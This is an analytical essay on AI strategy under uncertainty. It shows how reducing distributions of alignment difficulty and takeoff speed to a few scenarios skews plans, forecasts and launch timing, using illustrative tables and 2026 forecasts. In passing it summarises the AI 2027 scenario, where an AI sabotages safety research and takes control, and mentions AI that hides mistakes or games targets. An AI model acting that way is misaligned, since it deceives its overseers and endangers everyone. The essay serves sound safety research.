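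Correlation between two factors is a reasonable argument for combining them into one scale, but it also widens the distribution. Suppose the years of safety work are the product of two independent factors, equally uncertain in logarithms, which together give the example's standard deviation of 1.5. If the factors instead had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would rise to 2.0 and the chance that ten years is too short would rise from 14 to 21 per cent. An analyst who merges the factors should therefore not reuse a spread that assumed they were independent.

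*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026) comes close to the opposite view, that a single obstacle blocks every approach and most technical safety work makes no progress on it. If so, ten years of work could bring researchers no closer to a solution than one year would, unless they worked on that obstacle.

An easy technical problem can also go unsolved. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) disputes Hubinger's confidence about the easy end of the range and argues that humanity probably still dies unless governments and developers take extinction risk more seriously. A threshold calculation can include this objection because success depends on both how much work the problem requires and how much people do.

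### Four plans for safety work

Suppose a government must choose among plans that allow 1, 3, 10 or 15 years of safety work. The three- and ten-year plans correspond to the longest times in Greenblatt's plans B and A, which need the most political will. Waiting also has a cost, since a rival might launch first or some other disaster might happen. Assume that these risks take away 0, 5, 15 and 22 percentage points of success respectively. If F(t) is the chance that t years of work are enough and c(t) is the cost of waiting, then

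net success = F(t) − c(t)

The table applies this to the example distribution and to six approximations of it. All the figures are illustrative.

| Method | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 15 years | Best-looking plan | True points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 32 | 56 | 71 | 69 | 10 years | 0 |
| Median alone | 0 | 95 | 85 | 78 | 3 years | 15 |
| Two equal cases at the quartiles | 50 | 45 | 85 | 78 | 10 years | 0 |
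| Swanson–Megill | 30 | 65 | 55 | 78 | 15 years | 2 |
| Pearson–Tukey | 18.5 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 3 years | 15 |
| Bracket means, 25/50/25 | 25 | 70 | 60 | 53 | 3 years | 15 |
| Bracket means, 50/45/5 | 50 | 45 | 80 | 73 | 10 years | 0 |

Pearson–Tukey was among the most accurate rules for the mean and variance of most distribution shapes, but here it loses 15 points. Its cases are at 0.17, 2 and 23.6 years, so work after the second year appears to add only delay. Swanson–Megill puts its hard case at 13.7 years, so extending the work from ten years to 15 appears to add 30 points of success. The true gain is about five points, and the extra delay subtracts seven. The two quartile cases lead to the right plan, but they make ten years of work look certain to succeed. A government relying on them would expect 85 per cent net success instead of 71 and might see no need for a fallback.

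With the full distribution, and with a free choice of how long to wait, the government should continue until

f(t) = c′(t)

where f is the probability density of difficulty and c′ is the cost of waiting per extra year. In words, it should stop when another year's chance of being the decisive one no longer exceeds the harm done by waiting that year. With three cases, f is zero everywhere except at three points. Each year between two points has a cost and no benefit, and the year that reaches a point gets the credit for its entire weight. The best-looking length of delay is therefore always the exact difficulty of one of the cases, or no delay at all. Whoever writes the scenarios has already reduced the possible answers to four.

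Small changes in belief can then change the plan substantially. If the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1.5 to 1.58, Swanson–Megill's hard case moves from 13.7 to 15.2 years. The longest plan, at 15 years, is then too short for the hard case, so the plan that looks best drops from 15 years to three. With the full distribution, the same change shifts no plan's net success by much more than one point, and ten years remains the best choice.

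So far the government has had to commit to a length of time in advance. If it could tell when the work had succeeded, it could stop early and avoid the remaining penalty for waiting. Suppose we subtract only the penalty for the shortest of the four periods that is long enough to finish the work. A plan to continue for up to 15 years then has a net success of 83 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a limit of ten. The longer limit does better because the government uses the last five years only if the first ten have failed, when they have a 37 per cent chance of success.

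Recognising success is worth 12 points in this example, far more than the two points that separate the ten- and 15-year plans. This supports Anthropic's decision to put much of its research into finding out how safe AI systems are and which scenario is true. However, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that the resources needed to verify alignment rise exponentially with difficulty, and that at the higher levels even realistic simulations and interpretability tests may give a false sense of security. A government that mistook apparent success for real success would stop too soon in the cases where the extra years mattered.

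### Research on middle difficulties

Anthropic expects safety research to have the most impact in intermediate scenarios. If alignment is easy, catastrophe is unlikely anyway, and if it is impossible, more research cannot solve it. This reasoning is largely sound, since extra research decides the outcome only if alignment takes more work than would happen without it, but no more than would happen with it.

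But "intermediate" covers a range of difficulty much wider than the amount of work any research programme can add. The next table shows how much each doubling of total safety work adds to the chance of success. The log-uniform column assumes belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 100 years.

| Total safety work | Example distribution | Log-uniform | 25–50–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
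| 0.75 to 1.5 years | 17 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| 1.5 to 3 years | 18 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| 3 to 6 years | 16 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| 6 to 12 years | 12 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| 12 to 24 years | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |

A funder who used the three cases would pay a lot to get from 1.5 years of work to three, but nothing to get from three to 12, even though that second increase adds 28 points in the example distribution. In that distribution, an extra doubling of work helps most in the middle, but only by a small margin. Each doubling also takes more resources than the one before, so an extra year of work helps most when little has been done.

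Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose essay on problems of unknown difficulty supplied the 30 per cent test for ignorance, starts from the same all-or-nothing assumption as the four plans. If belief is roughly flat on a logarithmic scale, each doubling helps equally, as in the table's middle column. If z units of resources have failed to solve the problem and the upper limit is y, the chance that one more unit will solve it is

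1 / (z ln(y/z))

A separate model for someone who knows almost nothing about the problem also gives a chance proportional to 1/z. In both models, the amount of work already done matters a great deal, and the upper limit much less.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt uses this to estimate the value of research. One more dollar now is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, k measures how tractable the problem is, and z is total spending so far. If there is a probability p of success by the time total spending reaches y, then k = p / ln(y/z). Suppose a funder thinks success might take up to 100 times the work done so far, but the right figure is 10,000 times. For the same p, this hundredfold error only doubles the estimate of k, since ln 100 is 4.6 and ln 10,000 is 9.2. Misplacing a single case even slightly did far more harm in the four-plan example. Alignment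 differs from Cotton-Barratt's setting in an important way, because the formula values an earlier solution, whereas a solution to alignment may be worth little if it arrives after a misaligned superintelligence.

The logarithmic model also fails for some problems. Cotton-Barratt notes that a known but slow solution would put a spike in the distribution, and that the distribution may have more than one hump when people have distinct ideas about how to solve a problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds that some problems may be unsolvable in theory, in which case extra spending would achieve nothing. For alignment, a funder could put some probability on level 10 and spread the rest smoothly. A 20 per cent chance of impossibility would cut every gain in the table's first two columns by a fifth but leave the ratios between them unchanged.

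Some research can make matters worse. Martin argues that a technique too weak to solve alignment may hide bad behaviour while making AI more capable, though nobody knows in advance which techniques are too weak. Suppose a technique for level L brings a gain g if the difficulty D is exactly L and does harm h if the difficulty is greater. Work on it is worthwhile if

P(D = L) × g > P(D > L) × h

With equal weights on the ten levels, improving RLHF (level 2) passes this test only if the harm is less than an eighth of the gain. With equal weights on three scenarios, and with RLHF credited for solving the whole easy scenario, the harm can be up to half the gain. Merging the easy levels makes the acceptable harm look four times as large because the analyst credits RLHF with cases that need no technique or a stronger one.

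Toby Ord takes a similar approach to dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), arguing that nobody should pick a side between "short" and "long" timelines for transformative AI because a reasonable distribution covers both. In one forecast Ord analyses, transformative AI has only a 35 per cent chance of arriving in the most likely presidential term, so a plan made for that term alone would probably be wrong. Ord recommends spreading work across the range and leaning somewhat towards early arrival, when society would be least prepared. The equivalent for alignment would be to give the hard cases somewhat more effort than their probability alone warrants.

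*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret as a common planning error, along with discarding the error bars around a forecast. Among the four plans for safety work, the 15-year plan could fall at most 22 points short of the best choice, while each of the others could fall at least 90 points short. Minimising regret therefore selects the 15-year plan, which loses only two points in the example. But the rule ignores probabilities, so it would still select 15 years if the chance of needing between ten and 15 years were one in a thousand.

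### Scenarios as a way to build a portfolio

Anthropic describes a "portfolio approach" in which it avoids betting on one scenario and looks for research that would help in several. Better training methods might solve the problem in intermediate scenarios, and their failure would be a warning in pessimistic ones. Better tests could show that AI is safe or convince other people that it is not. Because the scenarios are a checklist for choosing research and were not designed for calculating expected values, omitting a scenario matters more than misjudging a probability.

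A simple model shows why. Suppose that the returns to spending are logarithmic, that each scenario needs its own kind of work, and that success is equally valuable in all of them. If scenario i has probability pᵢ and receives a share xᵢ of the budget, the funder wants to maximise

Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1

The extra benefit per unit of spending in each scenario is pᵢ/xᵢ. These are equal at the best allocation, so each scenario's share of the budget equals its probability. Suppose the true probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent for the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, but the funder splits the money equally. This is as bad as losing 7 per cent of the budget. If the funder instead gives the pessimistic scenario only 2 per cent and divides the rest in the right proportions, it is as bad as losing 26 per cent. Rough weights are therefore acceptable so long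 as no plausible scenario goes almost unfunded.

This defence of scenarios holds when a funder can divide the budget between them and when work for one scenario does not undo work for another. Interpretability research and advice to policymakers mostly meet these conditions. Improving RLHF may not, if it hides problems in the harder scenarios. A government also cannot divide a delay to superintelligence between scenarios. It can wait three years in one and 15 in another only if it can tell in time which scenario it is in.

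Training the most capable models raises a similar problem. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to work on these models because some problems may appear only in them, but it acknowledges that this could speed up the release of dangerous technology. The extra speed does little harm in the optimistic scenario but could be disastrous in the pessimistic one, so a company cannot weigh the outcomes without estimating roughly how likely each one is. In 2023, Anthropic proposed committing to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. Such a rule lets the company postpone the choice until it has more evidence, but the standards still have to reflect how likely a model that passes every test is to be dangerous.

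## Takeoff speed as slow or fast

People use "slow" and "fast" to describe several quantities at once, and a takeoff can be slow by one measure and fast by another. These words therefore cause more confusion about takeoff than "easy" and "hard" do about alignment.

### What "slow" has meant

Bostrom classified takeoffs only by their duration, whereas Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today. A takeoff that is slow by this definition could double world output in four years and double it again in the fifth. Bostrom would have called a transition of that length moderate.

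The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that newcomers hear "slow" and assume they have more time. It proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements for "slow" and "fast". Christiano's followers mostly mean that progress is smooth, and smooth progress may well reach superintelligence sooner. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, that help starts early and adds up. In a sharp takeoff, developers make little serious use of AI in their own research until near the end.

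Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long Christiano's slow takeoff was supposed to last. One recalled it as the industrial revolution run a hundred times faster, or about a year and a half, while another thought Christiano had expected more like five to ten years. A third pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

Christiano's recent forecasts show that calling a takeoff "slow" reveals little about when it will happen. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he now sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. A policymaker who put off preparing because Christiano's view was classed as "slow" would have made a serious mistake.

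### Four quantities under one label

At least four quantities hide behind the label, and each matters to a different part of strategy.

| Quantity | A possible measure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Months from automated coding to superintelligence | Whether there is time for safety work during takeoff or people must finish it beforehand |
| Smoothness | The largest jump in ability between successive models | Whether tests on one model give warning about the next |
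| Start date | The year in which AI automates coding | How long governments have to negotiate and researchers have to prepare |
| State of the world | Economic growth before superintelligence arrives | Whether voters and officials already take AI seriously enough to support strict measures |

If each quantity took only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and "slow" and "fast" name two of them. Some of the other 14 are quite plausible. A commenter on the essay describes a takeoff that is smooth, short and late. Suppose that scaling up computing power is enough to reach superintelligence, which takes 10³⁴ operations to train, and that the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³. Either amount would take a long time to reach, so takeoff would start late, but the two are close together, so superintelligence might follow the first transformative AI by only a year. Strategists therefore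 can't rely on smoothness to provide time for safety work.

Economic growth can also move at a different pace from technical progress. The same commenter doubts that world output would grow by even 25 per cent a year before very superhuman AI arrived, if AI improved soon and mainly through better software. Such a takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, however many years the technical progress took. Another commenter measures the time between senior officials understanding what is coming and AI systems becoming capable of taking over. This measure may be more useful than the others for planning government action. Better communication with officials could lengthen that period without slowing AI progress.

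Two takeoffs can both be called "fast" but differ in who ends up with power. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a feedback loop confined to software from a "full-stack" one that also includes chip design and production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. A full-stack explosion might start more gradually and still become very fast. Regulating a handful of laboratories is a reasonable response to a software explosion but would miss much of a full-stack one.

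### Forecasts that give a distribution

Several researchers have built models that produce a range of takeoff lengths, so nobody has to classify takeoff as simply slow or fast, though each model defines the start and end of takeoff differently.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, describes how Davidson split AI research into many tasks and treated takeoff as the gap between AI that can do 20 per cent of them and AI that can do them all. The model measured this gap in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A larger gap meant a longer takeoff, while automating tasks along the way shortened it. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and software have since improved faster than those settings assumed,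 and with newer data the model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start later, when AI has already fully automated AI research. They estimate how much progress software improvements alone would then produce in a short time, measured in years of progress at recent rates. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in under one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. Drawing the line between slow and fast at three years therefore groups outcomes of three to ten years' progress (40 per cent) with outcomes of more than ten (20 per cent), although the second group leaves much less time to react.

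Four inputs produce that spread:

- the initial boost to software progress when AI takes over the research;
- the returns to further research, which determine whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find;
- the distance to the physical limits of software efficiency;
- how much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel.

The third is especially speculative. In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author accepted that uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Although the simulations sampled from continuous ranges, they still excluded some extreme outcomes because someone had to choose where each range ended.

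The AI Futures Model covers the whole path from an automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. After that comes AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

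After coding is automated, the length of takeoff depends mostly on what AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Taste improves as AI improves, but new ideas also get harder to find. Let b be the time that each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes, as a fraction of the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes t years, then n doublings take

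t × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

The project's median estimate of b when only taste improves is 1.2, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, b is below 1 and doublings speed up. In 17 per cent, it is below about 0.7, the value in the older model behind *AI 2027*. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 1.6 years when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. Using the average b of 0.95 gives four years, but the average of the two results is 7.3 years. Takeoffs in the full model are faster at any given b because computing power and coding also improve.

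Including growth in computing power also makes the two peaks in the model's distribution of takeoff speeds less pronounced. The older model held computing power fixed, so simulated takeoffs tended either to accelerate sharply or to fizzle out. When computing power grows, takeoffs that would have fizzled out continue, and AI Futures Project reports that both very fast and very slow takeoffs become less likely. The two peaks that seem to justify the categories "slow" and "fast" therefore resulted partly from leaving out growth in computing power.

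Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, used it to estimate a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 per cent chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland then raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. Lifland considered short takeoffs more pressing, partly because people would still have time to deal with a long one after it started.

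Lifland also warned against estimating the length of takeoff by subtracting median dates. Lifland's median date was 2032 for automated coding and 2035 for AI that beats top experts, but the median time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because the wait for automated coding and the stage after it both have long upper tails, which push the median of their sum above the sum of their medians. Subtracting the median dates would therefore more than double the expected warning time.

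### The 2026 updates

The start date is even less certain than the duration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the original AI Futures Model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Model extrapolated from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR found that one parameter, which describes whether each successive doubling of task length gets easier, could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suggested that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up its developers' work would give a more precise date.

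By August the project had made much the same change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version in which AI already doubles coding speed, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. These values are Kokotajlo's median estimates, and they put the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months instead, the date would move to November 2027, a much smaller shift than the 21 years METR had found. The table gives the forecast each of the three made after considering everything, including other methods.

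| Forecaster | P10 | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are within 26 months of each other, but the 90th percentiles span 40 years. All three would support urgent preparation, but only Lifland and Halstead have much reason to fund work that pays off in the 2040s.

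The August model also allowed for the time needed to retrain AI after each software improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. AI Futures Project explains that Brendan Halstead then adjusted the model's takeoff lengths by hand. Each simulation was equally likely to have no upper limit or a limit of ten, five or two years, to reflect faster chip production. Each also had a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum, to reflect bottlenecks that the model might miss. The upper limit applies four cases to a continuous forecast, so takeoff lengths bunch up at exactly two, five and ten years. This doesn't harm a forecast of the date, but it could mislead anyone comparing a 23-month plan with a 25-month one.

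METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given a probability of under 4 per cent to a speed-up that large by November. A planner who had reduced the August distribution to its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would have had no case that covered it.

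The project's forecasters now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their simpler methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a somewhat later date if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

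This evidence bears on the start of takeoff much more than on its later stages. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is not evidence about the speed of the step from superhuman researcher to broad superhuman ability. People who expect that step to be slow usually attribute this to a shortage of data in fields outside AI research, which METR did not study. Someone who thought of takeoff as simply "slow" or "fast" might switch to "fast" because of METR's report, even though the report only justifies expecting an earlier start.

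Forecasters can disagree about these probabilities and still agree on what to do. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50 per cent. They agreed that either figure is high enough to need a serious plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and, like Ord, rejects plans that suit only one arrival date.

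### What the two endings of *AI 2027* claim

Takeoff is almost equally fast in both endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known pair of AI scenarios, even though they are called "race" and "slowdown". Before the story splits, AI automates coding in early 2027 and a leading American company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to carry on. In the race ending, it votes to continue, and misaligned AI eventually takes control and kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, and its AI turns out to be aligned. Superintelligence arrives soon after the vote in both endings.

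The AI 2027 team considered the race ending more likely and wrote it first, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 states that its scenario is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. The slowdown ending does not claim that a few months would be enough. Lifland told AXRP that the company in that ending could not be confident of success and "barely got by". The team had tried to write a good ending that would hold up even if alignment took much longer, but could not find geopolitical events that seemed realistic.

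The dates in *AI 2027* weren't meant as a central estimate for the whole team, either. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since clarified that 2027 was their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so about four in five possible futures would be slower.

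Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

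### Work needed against time available

Suppose alignment succeeds if the work needed takes less time than is available. The work needed follows the example distribution, with a median of two years and a log standard deviation of 1.5. The time available is also lognormal, with a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 1, so its 10th percentile is about three months and its 90th is 3.6 years. For now, we assume the two are independent. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

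Success depends on the difference between two logarithms, which follows a bell curve. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, so

P(success) = Φ((ln 1 − ln 2) / √(1.5² + 1²)) = Φ(−0.384) = 35%

where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve.

A strategist might use the quartiles to draw a two-by-two grid, with alignment easy or hard and takeoff fast or slow. Easy alignment takes 0.73 years and hard alignment 5.5, while a fast takeoff lasts 0.51 years and a slow one 1.96. Each combination has a probability of 25 per cent. Only easy alignment with a slow takeoff succeeds, so the estimated probability of success is 25 per cent.

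Now suppose a policy could make takeoff last longer. The table's last column uses a larger grid, which applies the 25–50–25 shortcut to each unknown.

| Takeoff lasts longer by | True success | Two-by-two grid | Three-by-three grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.0% | 25% | 31% |
| 30% | 40.6% | 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 43.7% | 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 48.9% | 50% | 38% |
| 110% | 51.1% | 50% | 63% |

Lengthening takeoff by 30 per cent actually adds 5.5 percentage points, but the two-by-two grid shows no benefit. Lengthening it by 50 per cent adds 8.6 points, but the grid shows 25. If the 30 per cent policy also did harm equivalent to three points, it would still be worth adopting, but someone relying on the grid would reject it. If the 50 per cent policy did harm equivalent to 15 points, they would adopt it even though it would make matters worse by more than six points overall. The larger grid is nearly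 right about the 30 per cent policy by chance, but it shows no extra benefit between 30 and 90 per cent, then a jump of 25 points just after takeoff doubles in length.

The grids give poor estimates because they seldom include a combination near the line between success and failure. The outcome depends only on the ratio of the time the work takes to the time available, which is lognormal with a median of 2. Making takeoff 30 per cent longer changes the outcome only if this ratio is between 1 and 1.3, which has a probability of 5.5 per cent. In the two-by-two grid, the failure closest to the line has a ratio of 1.43, so a policy that lengthens takeoff by less than 43 per cent appears to have no effect, while one that lengthens it by slightly more appears to have a large effect.

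A pause, which adds a fixed number of months, gives a similar result. In the two-by-two grid, a 10-week pause achieves nothing, while a 12-week pause adds 25 points. In the full calculation, a three-month pause adds about 5.5 points, with no sudden jump at nearby lengths. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on a pause of about this length, so a reader who judged its effect by comparing the two endings would greatly overestimate it.

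The grid also underestimates the chance of success in fast takeoffs, since none of its fast cases succeed unless something slows them down. In the full distribution, 18 per cent of takeoffs shorter than the median succeed, because the work is sometimes easy enough to finish in time. A funder who relied on the grid might give up on fast takeoffs, even though they account for about a quarter of all successes.

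The example's takeoff is shorter and more certain than the one in Lifland's interview. With the interview's median of two years and 80th percentile of ten, the chance of success would be 50 per cent. Lengthening takeoff by 30 per cent would add 4.3 points and by 50 per cent would add 6.6, while the two-by-two grid would again show 0 and 25. The time from automated coder to superintelligence is only a rough measure of the time available for safety work, because researchers can start earlier and may lose control before superintelligence arrives.

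### When hard alignment and fast takeoff go together

So far the example has treated difficulty and speed as independent. There is a one-in-ten chance that the alignment work takes more than 13.7 years and a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts less than about three months, so the chance of both is 1 per cent. If hard alignment tends to come with fast takeoff, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of difficulty and speed, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. This assumes that the logarithms jointly follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Other kinds of dependence could raise the chance further, up to 10 per cent if the two extremes always coincided.

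The next table shows how the link affects the other results. A positive correlation means that harder alignment goes with faster takeoff.

| Correlation | Both in their worst tenth | Chance of success | Gain from 30% longer takeoff | Work exceeds 20 times the time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Under 0.1% | 30.0% | 7.2 points | 4% |
| 0 | 1% | 35.0% | 5.5 points | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 37.5% | 4.6 points | 15% |

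In this example, success becomes slightly more likely when bad luck on one unknown comes with bad luck on the other. Good luck on the two also comes together, so the outcomes are more spread out. The typical case fails, since the median work is twice the median time, and a wider spread therefore moves more cases into success than out of it. If the typical case succeeded, a wider spread would make success less likely. The wider spread also leaves fewer cases close to the line between success and failure, which makes a modest slowdown less useful, and puts more cases hopelessly far from success.

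The two-by-two grid can represent the link between difficulty and speed only by changing the probabilities of its four combinations. At a correlation of 0.5, "hard and fast" rises from 25 to 33 per cent, and so does "easy and slow". Estimated success therefore rises by eight points, when the true rise is 2.5. The chance of extreme difficulty and extreme speed occurring together more than triples, but the grid shows only that "hard and fast" has grown by a third.

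No one has observed a complete takeoff, so the correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is a matter of argument. One reason to expect a positive correlation is that the two could have a shared cause. A new training method that suddenly produced much more capable AI would shorten takeoff and also make years of safety research on older systems less relevant. A commenter on the essay about "slow" takeoff argued that even rapid progress may feel slow to people if they can learn from each generation of AI how to control the next. The commenter doubted that they can, thinking that alignment is extremely hard where it matters most and need not advance along with capabilities.

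An early start may also contribute to the link, because it leaves less time for safety work beforehand and so more to do once takeoff begins. In the AI Futures Model, early starts go with fast takeoffs. Among simulations in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027, 35 per cent have a b below the older model's value, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations. Some of this comes from parameters that speed up research both before and after coding is automated, and some comes from correlations that the builders chose themselves. Kokotajlo was not sure they had the direction right. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo suspected a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then.

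There are also reasons to expect the opposite link. The AI that speeds up capabilities could speed up safety research too. If it makes safety work a times faster, success requires only that

work needed < a × time available

Doubling *a* helps as much as doubling the length of takeoff, and in the example it raises the chance of success from 35 to 50 per cent. If *a* is highest in the fastest takeoffs, much of the harm from speed disappears. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, although Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

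Difficult alignment might slow takeoff. AI Futures Project records that Halstead thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would be what holds back the automated coder. A company cannot hand its research over to AI that hides mistakes or games its targets, so takeoff could start later and go more slowly if alignment is very hard.

There are arguments for either sign of the correlation, so it makes sense to test a policy against both. If lengthening takeoff by 30 per cent did harm equivalent to three points, it would be worthwhile in every row of the table. At six points, it would be worthwhile only if hard alignment went with slow takeoff.

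## When to launch superintelligence: a model in which the middle case matters most

In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the best choice is to launch superintelligence within a year if safety progress is very slow or very fast, but to wait more than nine years if it is moderate. A strategist who tested only a slow case and a fast case would get the same advice from both, and could wrongly conclude that the speed of safety progress doesn't matter. That conclusion would be safe if the best policy moved steadily in one direction as the speed rose, because the best policy for any speed in between would then fall between those for the two extremes.

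### Counting the life-years of people now alive

Bostrom judges launch dates by a person-affecting standard, which counts only people alive today. The aim is to maximise their life expectancy. By this standard, human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom supposes, better medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching now would raise life expectancy whenever the risk of failure was below 97 per cent. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

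Waiting makes the surgery safer, but some patients die before it takes place. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ = 1/1400 the rate afterwards, and p₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). The life expectancy of people now alive is then

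E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the number of years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling common factors gives

p₀(m₀ + r) e^(−rt) = m₀ − m₁

The left side is the benefit of waiting slightly longer and the right side is the cost. Solving for t gives the best wait:

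t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that a government repeating this calculation every year would always find a reason to wait longer. That would not happen in this model, because each year the risk falls and the calculated wait shortens by one year.

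### Why both extremes favour an early launch

The formula divides how far the risk should fall before launch (the logarithm) by how fast it falls (r). Faster progress makes it worth holding out for a much safer launch, but it also reduces the time needed to reach a given level of safety. The first effect is stronger when progress is slow, so a small increase in r lengthens the wait. Once progress is fast, the second effect is stronger and a further increase shortens the wait.

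In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. With that as the starting risk, the formula gives the following results.

| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 50% | 700 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |
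| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,231 years |
| 99% | 1.0 years | 0.5% | 1,360 years |

The longest wait is 9.6 years, when safety work cuts the risk by about 7.6 per cent a year. If it cuts the risk by less than 2.3 per cent a year, waiting is not worthwhile. Someone who tested only rates of 1 and 99 per cent would see waits of zero and one year, and might advise a government to prepare for a launch within a year however safety research went.

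Bostrom concedes that the 1,400-year figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it barely affects the wait. Even if nobody ever died after a successful launch, the wait at 10 per cent progress would only fall from 9.4 to 9.1 years.

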